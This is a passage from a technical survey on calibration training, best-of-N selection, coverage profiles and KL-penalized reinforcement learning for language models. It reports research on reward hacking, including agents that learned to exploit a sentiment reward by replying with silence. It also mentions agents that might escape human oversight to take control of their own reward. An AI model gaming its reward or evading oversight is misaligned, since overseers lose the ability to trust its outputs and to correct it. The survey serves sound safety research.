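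| Mathematics | Correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

Rewarding only correctness lowered the calibration error on familiar questions because accuracy rose toward the model's inflated confidence. On HotpotQA, the remaining error of 37 points is exactly what a model would have if it were right 63% of the time and always reported 100% confidence. The model's confidence there was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, where accuracy barely improved, the calibration error grew.

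Adding the calibration reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 3 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from lowering the model's overall confidence. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence. Still, given one right and one wrong answer at random, the trained model's confidence was higher for the right one about 69% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

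Both the calibration reward and the written analysis of uncertainty reduced calibration error, but the reward had a much larger effect. Without the analysis, the calibration-trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 37 to 34 points.

The remaining errors of 21 to 25 points on unfamiliar questions are large. When asked one of those questions repeatedly, a model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers, so that their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

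### Costs and later methods

Researchers disagree about whether calibration training makes models less accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B but lowered its accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with their main method. When they first fine-tuned the mathematics model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell further, to 18 points, but its accuracy on those questions dropped to 43.8%, below that of the base model. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the training procedure as well as the reward.

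Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model samples. If a model states 95% confidence after almost every answer, it rarely samples 40% on a hard question, so training rarely reinforces the lower number even when it would earn more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by adding supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. This stage teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence levels, with targets based on its own sampled answers, but doesn't train it to imitate the incorrect reasoning in those samples. Across 16 tests and with several reinforcement learning methods, this improved both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

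*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead replaces the model's stated confidence with a separate output that computes it. A stated number is sampled randomly as tokens, which adds noise to the training signal. The separate output is always the same for a given answer, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it. The model also learns more from surprising results, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. Of the methods compared, this one had the best accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

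### Recalibrating a finished model

Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked very poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a choice between two options, this temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities and kept the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

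Damani and colleagues' results include both situations. The HotpotQA model trained only for correctness stated nearly the same confidence for every answer, so rescaling could not identify its mistakes. But the average probability of its answer tokens was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time, slightly more often than the calibration-trained model's stated confidence was. These token probabilities had an error of 36 points because they were far too high overall, but they still contained information that rescaling could use.

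A developer can also train a second model to judge the answers. On HotpotQA, such a classifier reduced the error from 37 to 7 points without changing the answers. On unfamiliar questions, its error was 24 points, close to the 21 points of the model trained with the calibration reward. However, using a classifier requires running two large models.

Further fine-tuning is another option. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs after reinforcement learning, to make its confidence reliable again. As an example use, the paper describes a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure. On TriviaQA, the system achieved 95% of the largest possible accuracy gain with 58% of the lookups. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues add a term for calibration error to the fine-tuning loss. They distinguish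 a "calibratable" regime, in which the error can reach zero, from a "non-calibratable" one.

Studies of these repairs don't show how often models need them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, tests its method on four models chosen partly for their notably poor calibration. A temperature fitted on one set of questions may also fail on another. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with chain-of-thought, post-training can leave a model overconfident on competition mathematics and underconfident on school mathematics. A single temperature that corrects one of these errors makes the other worse.

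## What remains after selection or reinforcement learning

The bounds describe single, unaltered samples from Q, but many deployed systems don't return these. Some generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, and most chatbots and agents have been trained with reinforcement learning to produce higher-scoring outputs. As with truncation, the final outputs then have a different distribution, Q′, which can be much further from P than Q is.

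### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N independent outputs and returns the one that a scoring program ranks highest. The result can belong to an event A only if at least one of the N samples does, so

Q′(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q(A))^N ≤ N × Q(A).

The first two quantities are equal when every output in A scores above every other output. In that case, selecting from 1,000 samples can raise the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in 1,000, and selecting from a million samples can raise it to 63%.

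If an event A never occurs in the data, Q(A) is at most 1 − e^(−K), so Q′(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−NK). Selecting from N samples therefore weakens the guarantee as much as multiplying the excess loss K by N. If harmful outputs never occur in the data and K = 0.001 nats, at most 0.1% of unselected samples are harmful, but up to 63% of the outputs chosen from 1,000 samples can be.

Selection can also make a model safer. If every harmful output scores below every harmless one, the system returns a harmful output only when all N samples are harmful.

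*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected output. When every possible output is very improbable, as with long texts, selecting the best of N samples multiplies an output's probability by about N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's samples that score lower. With N = 10, the top-ranked outputs become almost ten times as likely, and those in the middle of the ranking become about 50 times less likely.

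Beirami and colleagues prove that KL(Q′||Q) is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Many papers had stated that the two are equal, but the divergence can be smaller. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large N is.

For 1,000 samples, the formula gives 5.9 nats. The factor-of-N limit is much stronger than a 5.9-nat limit on the divergence alone. Some other Q′ within 5.9 nats of Q could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 48%, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 samples can raise it only to one in 1,000.

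### When the scorer is wrong

The score often comes from a reward model, which can be wrong about unusual outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than all the good ones, and the reward model ranks everything else correctly. The reward model ranks only about 0.2% of random pairs of outputs incorrectly. But a system that returns the highest-scoring sample will return a bad output 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000 and 99% of the time with 5,000.

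*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model is vulnerable to reward hacking when N is large. With an ideal choice of N, it can perform optimally, but only under strict conditions on the base model.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They measure how often the chosen output beats a plain sample, instead of its average true reward, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant that penalizes raising an output's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its base-model probability. The variant's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

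### The coverage profile

Best-of-N can find a good output only if the base model generates one often enough. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. For a prompt x and a response y,

Cov(N) = the probability, under the data, that P(y|x)/Q(y|x) ≥ N.

This is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better.

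Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is enough for best-of-N to work when the scorer is accurate. Suppose 2% of the data's responses are at least 100 times less likely under the model than in the data, so Cov(100) = 0.02. With 921 samples per prompt, best-of-N's average score is at most 3 percentage points below the demonstrator's. Two of those points come from the 2% of responses that the model makes too unlikely, and the third allows for bad luck in sampling.

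A low coverage profile is also necessary for best-of-N to work on every possible task. If a task rewards only responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the demonstrator, the demonstrator succeeds with probability Cov(2N). Drawing N samples raises the model's chance of success by at most a factor of N, so best-of-N succeeds at most half as often as the demonstrator.

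### A bound from the excess loss

Write r for the ratio P/Q of a response. K is the average of ln r over the data, and Cov(N) is the share of the data for which ln r is at least ln N. If ln r were never negative, Cov(N) could be at most K/ln N. But ln r is negative wherever the model gives a response more probability than the data does, and correcting for this weakens the bound slightly:

1. The average of r under Q is 1. K therefore equals the average of r ln r − r + 1 under Q, and this expression is never negative.
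2. Leaving out every response with r below N can only lower the total.
3. Each remaining response contributes ln r − 1 + 1/r times its probability under P. That factor rises with r, so it is greater than ln N − 1.
4. K is therefore at least Cov(N) × (ln N − 1).

For N greater than e, this gives

Cov(N) ≤ K/(ln N − 1) = K/ln(N/e).

Unlike Pinsker's bound, this one is informative at any finite K if N is large enough, but the required N grows exponentially with K. To guarantee that Cov(N) is at most 10%, N must be about 60,000 when K is 1 nat and about 10²¹⁷ when K is 50 nats. Chen and colleagues show that a bound based on K alone cannot be much better.

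### Good coverage with a large K

A model's coverage profile can be much lower than its K suggests, because a few responses can account for most of K. For example, the earlier model that never writes poems, which make up 1% of its training data, has an infinite K but a coverage profile of only 1%, however large N is.

Training can easily produce such a model. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a learner sees 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that it sees no heads. If so, the model with the lowest training loss gives heads a probability of zero. This makes K infinite, but the coverage profile is 0.1%.

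Chen and colleagues generalize this example to the model with the lowest log loss on n training examples, assuming realizability. Their bound on its coverage profile is, up to constants, the sum of two terms. The first is the complexity of the model class divided by n ln N, so it shrinks as N grows. The second is divided only by n, but it uses a much coarser measure of complexity, which treats two models as the same unless their probabilities differ by a large factor. Neither term depends explicitly on output length. By contrast, for some simple classes, any method that picks a model from the class has at least a 25% probability of picking one whose K is at least T/(4n).

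The proof relies on log loss penalizing omissions. If a model gives many of the data's responses at most 1/N of their probability under P, a similar share of the training examples will usually contain such responses. Each of those examples adds about ln N nats to the model's loss relative to P's, so the model is unlikely to have the lowest training loss.

Ordinary training may not find the model with the lowest loss. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of stochastic gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens as sequences get longer. Rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes this dependence on length.

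### Experiments on graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph consists of layers of numbered nodes. The model receives a list of the connections and must output a path from the first node to the last, avoiding dead ends.

One experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was possible. In another 5%, half of the layers had two usable nodes, and the demonstrator chose between them by a rule too hard for the model to learn from the available data. In the last 1%, the demonstrator chose at random among 16 paths. By the end of training, K was proportional to path length, while the coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths.

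The difficult 5% explain why. If a model guesses independently at each fork, it gives the demonstrator's path a probability 16 times too low in the shortest graphs, which have four forks, and 4,096 times too low in the longest, which have twelve. The loss on such a path triples from 2.8 to 8.3 nats. But the coverage profile for N = 10 counts each of these paths once, so they contribute 5% at every length.

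In another experiment, results were worse when K was lower. The demonstrator followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model couldn't tell which kind of graph it had. The table compares two idealized models that make no other mistakes.

| Probability the model gives to the common and the rare rule | K, nats | Correct with one sample | At least one correct in eight samples |
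|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Minimizing log loss leads to the second model, which is better for a user who takes one sample and worse for one who can check eight samples. Similarly, in the trained transformers, K fell throughout training, but the coverage profile improved and then got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted the success of best-of-N better than K did.

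Developers can't measure the coverage profile directly, because they don't know P. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each version, they count how often another version gives a held-out response at least N times more probability, and they choose the version whose worst count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked better versions for best-of-N than choosing the lowest K did. *TailSFT* (2026) uses a different substitute, pass@K at a large K. (Here K is the number of samples, and pass@K is the chance that at least one of them is correct.)

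Robot training shows the same pattern. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that later versions of a robot's control model can have a higher average success rate but a lower chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. These versions succeed more reliably in situations the robot already handles and less often in difficult ones.

Good coverage means the model leaves out little of the data, but it doesn't limit what the model adds. The 99% junk model gives every response from the data at least 1/100 of its probability in the data, so Cov(N) is zero for every N above 100. 1,000 samples from this model almost always include a good one, which an accurate scorer can pick out. If the scorer rates junk higher, selection makes junk even more common.

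### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward only outputs that the model samples. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one prominent view, that reinforcement learning mainly increases the probability of successful behaviors that the base model already produces occasionally. The evidence is that the trained model does better than the base model with a few samples per problem, but the base model often catches up when both get many.

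In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(Q′||Q),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best possible Q′ has a simple form: each output's probability is proportional to Q × exp(reward/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. The exact optimum therefore obeys the same kind of limit as best-of-N, with a factor of about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

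*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified version of this training, in which the reward applies to each token, and examines how the pretrained model's accuracy affects the plausibility of the trained model's text. A token is plausible here if it has positive probability under P. If the pretrained model gives implausible tokens a total probability of one in a million at some step, and β is 0.1, the optimal trained model gives them at most about 2%.

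Actual training may not reach the optimum, and some developers adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. A limit on KL(Q′||Q) alone guarantees less than reaching the optimum would. With a limit of 10 nats, an event with a probability of one in a million under Q can have a probability of 76% under Q′. But under any finite limit, an event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under Q′. So if the base model matched a safe demonstrator exactly, reinforcement learning with this penalty would never introduce an action that the demonstrator never takes.

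### Two small divergences and an infinite one

A real base model only approximates the demonstrator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of why this matters. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a dangerous button, but the base model presses it with probability 0.5%. Reinforcement learning then leaves the base model unchanged.

- KL(P||Q) is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the base model has almost no excess loss.
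- KL(Q′||Q) is zero, so the trained model pays no penalty.
- KL(Q′||P) is infinite, because the trained model sometimes does what the demonstrator never does.

If the penalty term, KL(Q′||Q), is limited to 1 nat, reinforcement learning could raise the probability of pressing the button to 30%. Pretraining limits the first divergence and the penalty limits the second, but together they don't limit the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

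A limit on total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability. Even if the base model copied the demonstrator perfectly, a limit of 0.01 would let the optimizer move 1% of the probability to an action the demonstrator never takes.

### Simple behavior after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues then ask how much a policy with nearly the highest possible reward has to differ from a base model that predicts as well as possible. Their base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions of all computable models of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. The theorem relies on the models described earlier that change their behavior after a new kind of event:

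1. Take a simple event that has not yet happened, and a policy that earns almost the highest possible reward.
2. For every program in the average, write a version that makes the same predictions until the event and then follows this policy. The extra code must describe the event, the reward function and how high a reward to aim for. It also needs a search procedure that finds the policy. Call the total extra length D bits.
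3. Each modified program has at least 2^(−D) times the original's prior weight, and data from before the event can't change this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−D) of the total weight. The base model therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−D) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.
5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than D ln 2, so the KL divergence of the policy from the base model is at most 0.69 × D nats.

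This limit covers everything the agent does after the event. If D were 30 bits, the total would be at most 21 nats, an average of about 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions. An agent could also imitate the base model until the event, which would use none of the limit, and leave all of it for afterwards.

The demonstrator's actual habits don't appear in the result, and more training data makes little difference. The imitator that asks for help avoids the problem, as long as the true model is among those it considers plausible.

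### An experiment with Mixtral

To test whether a real model leaves similar room for simple behavior, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open base model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The teacher was an agent that started from Mixtral's predictions and learned by reinforcement learning. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

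A fixed penalty per token either had no effect on the agent or kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built the network so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral stayed within a set budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so mutual silence produced a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages, after which silence was the natural continuation of the transcript and used very little more.

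GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82%.

The researchers then doubled the conversation length but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as common as before for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat agents. A low divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how different an agent's behavior looks.

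A budget of 10 nats can make an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as in the button example.

### How far the theorem applies

The theorem assumes a predictor that nobody can build. The predictor averages over programs, including ones that search for a reward-maximizing plan, however much computation that takes. A network of fixed size can't contain all of them, so an elaborate plan would probably require more KL divergence from a real base model than the theorem allows, while silence is a much easier pattern to continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general, and that both the base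 model and the training were too weak to test the theory fully.

The theorem proves that a high-reward policy exists close to the base model, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The lack of a guarantee is less reassuring when reinforcement learning is stronger.

Finally, the result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad. The experiment used the sentiment score because it was easy to exploit. If the reward came from a flawless program for checking mathematical proofs, a policy close to the base model with nearly maximal reward would be useful. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that could take control of their own reward, and for these agents the highest reward might require escaping human oversight.

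### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the base model is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the true value of an output plus an error. They study the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. This policy almost always behaves like the base model but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

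Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the base model, and the policy raises this probability to 10/t. These outputs alone then add at least 10 to the average reward. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the base model in this case with that for a light tail, where the base model's probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability under the policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
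|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10 nats |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average reward takes a smaller change from the base model when it comes from rarer and more extreme outputs. If the enormous rewards are errors and true value has a light tail, the average true value stays about the same as the base model's. A reward with a fixed range rules out this failure, but it can cause others. For instance, a trading program with a capped reward can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

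Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The result requires independence. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and outputs within one standard deviation of the mean are called mediocre. The reward is exact for all other outputs, but for mediocre ones it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards then go mostly to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher rewards brings the average true value back to that of the base model.

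To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger one's rewards looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail. Its rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards, but producing the best one in 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, so rare outputs with far higher rewards may still exist.

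Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing too hard for a reward model lowers true quality. If reward models have light-tailed errors, the heavy-tail theorem doesn't explain this. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors aren't independent of quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.
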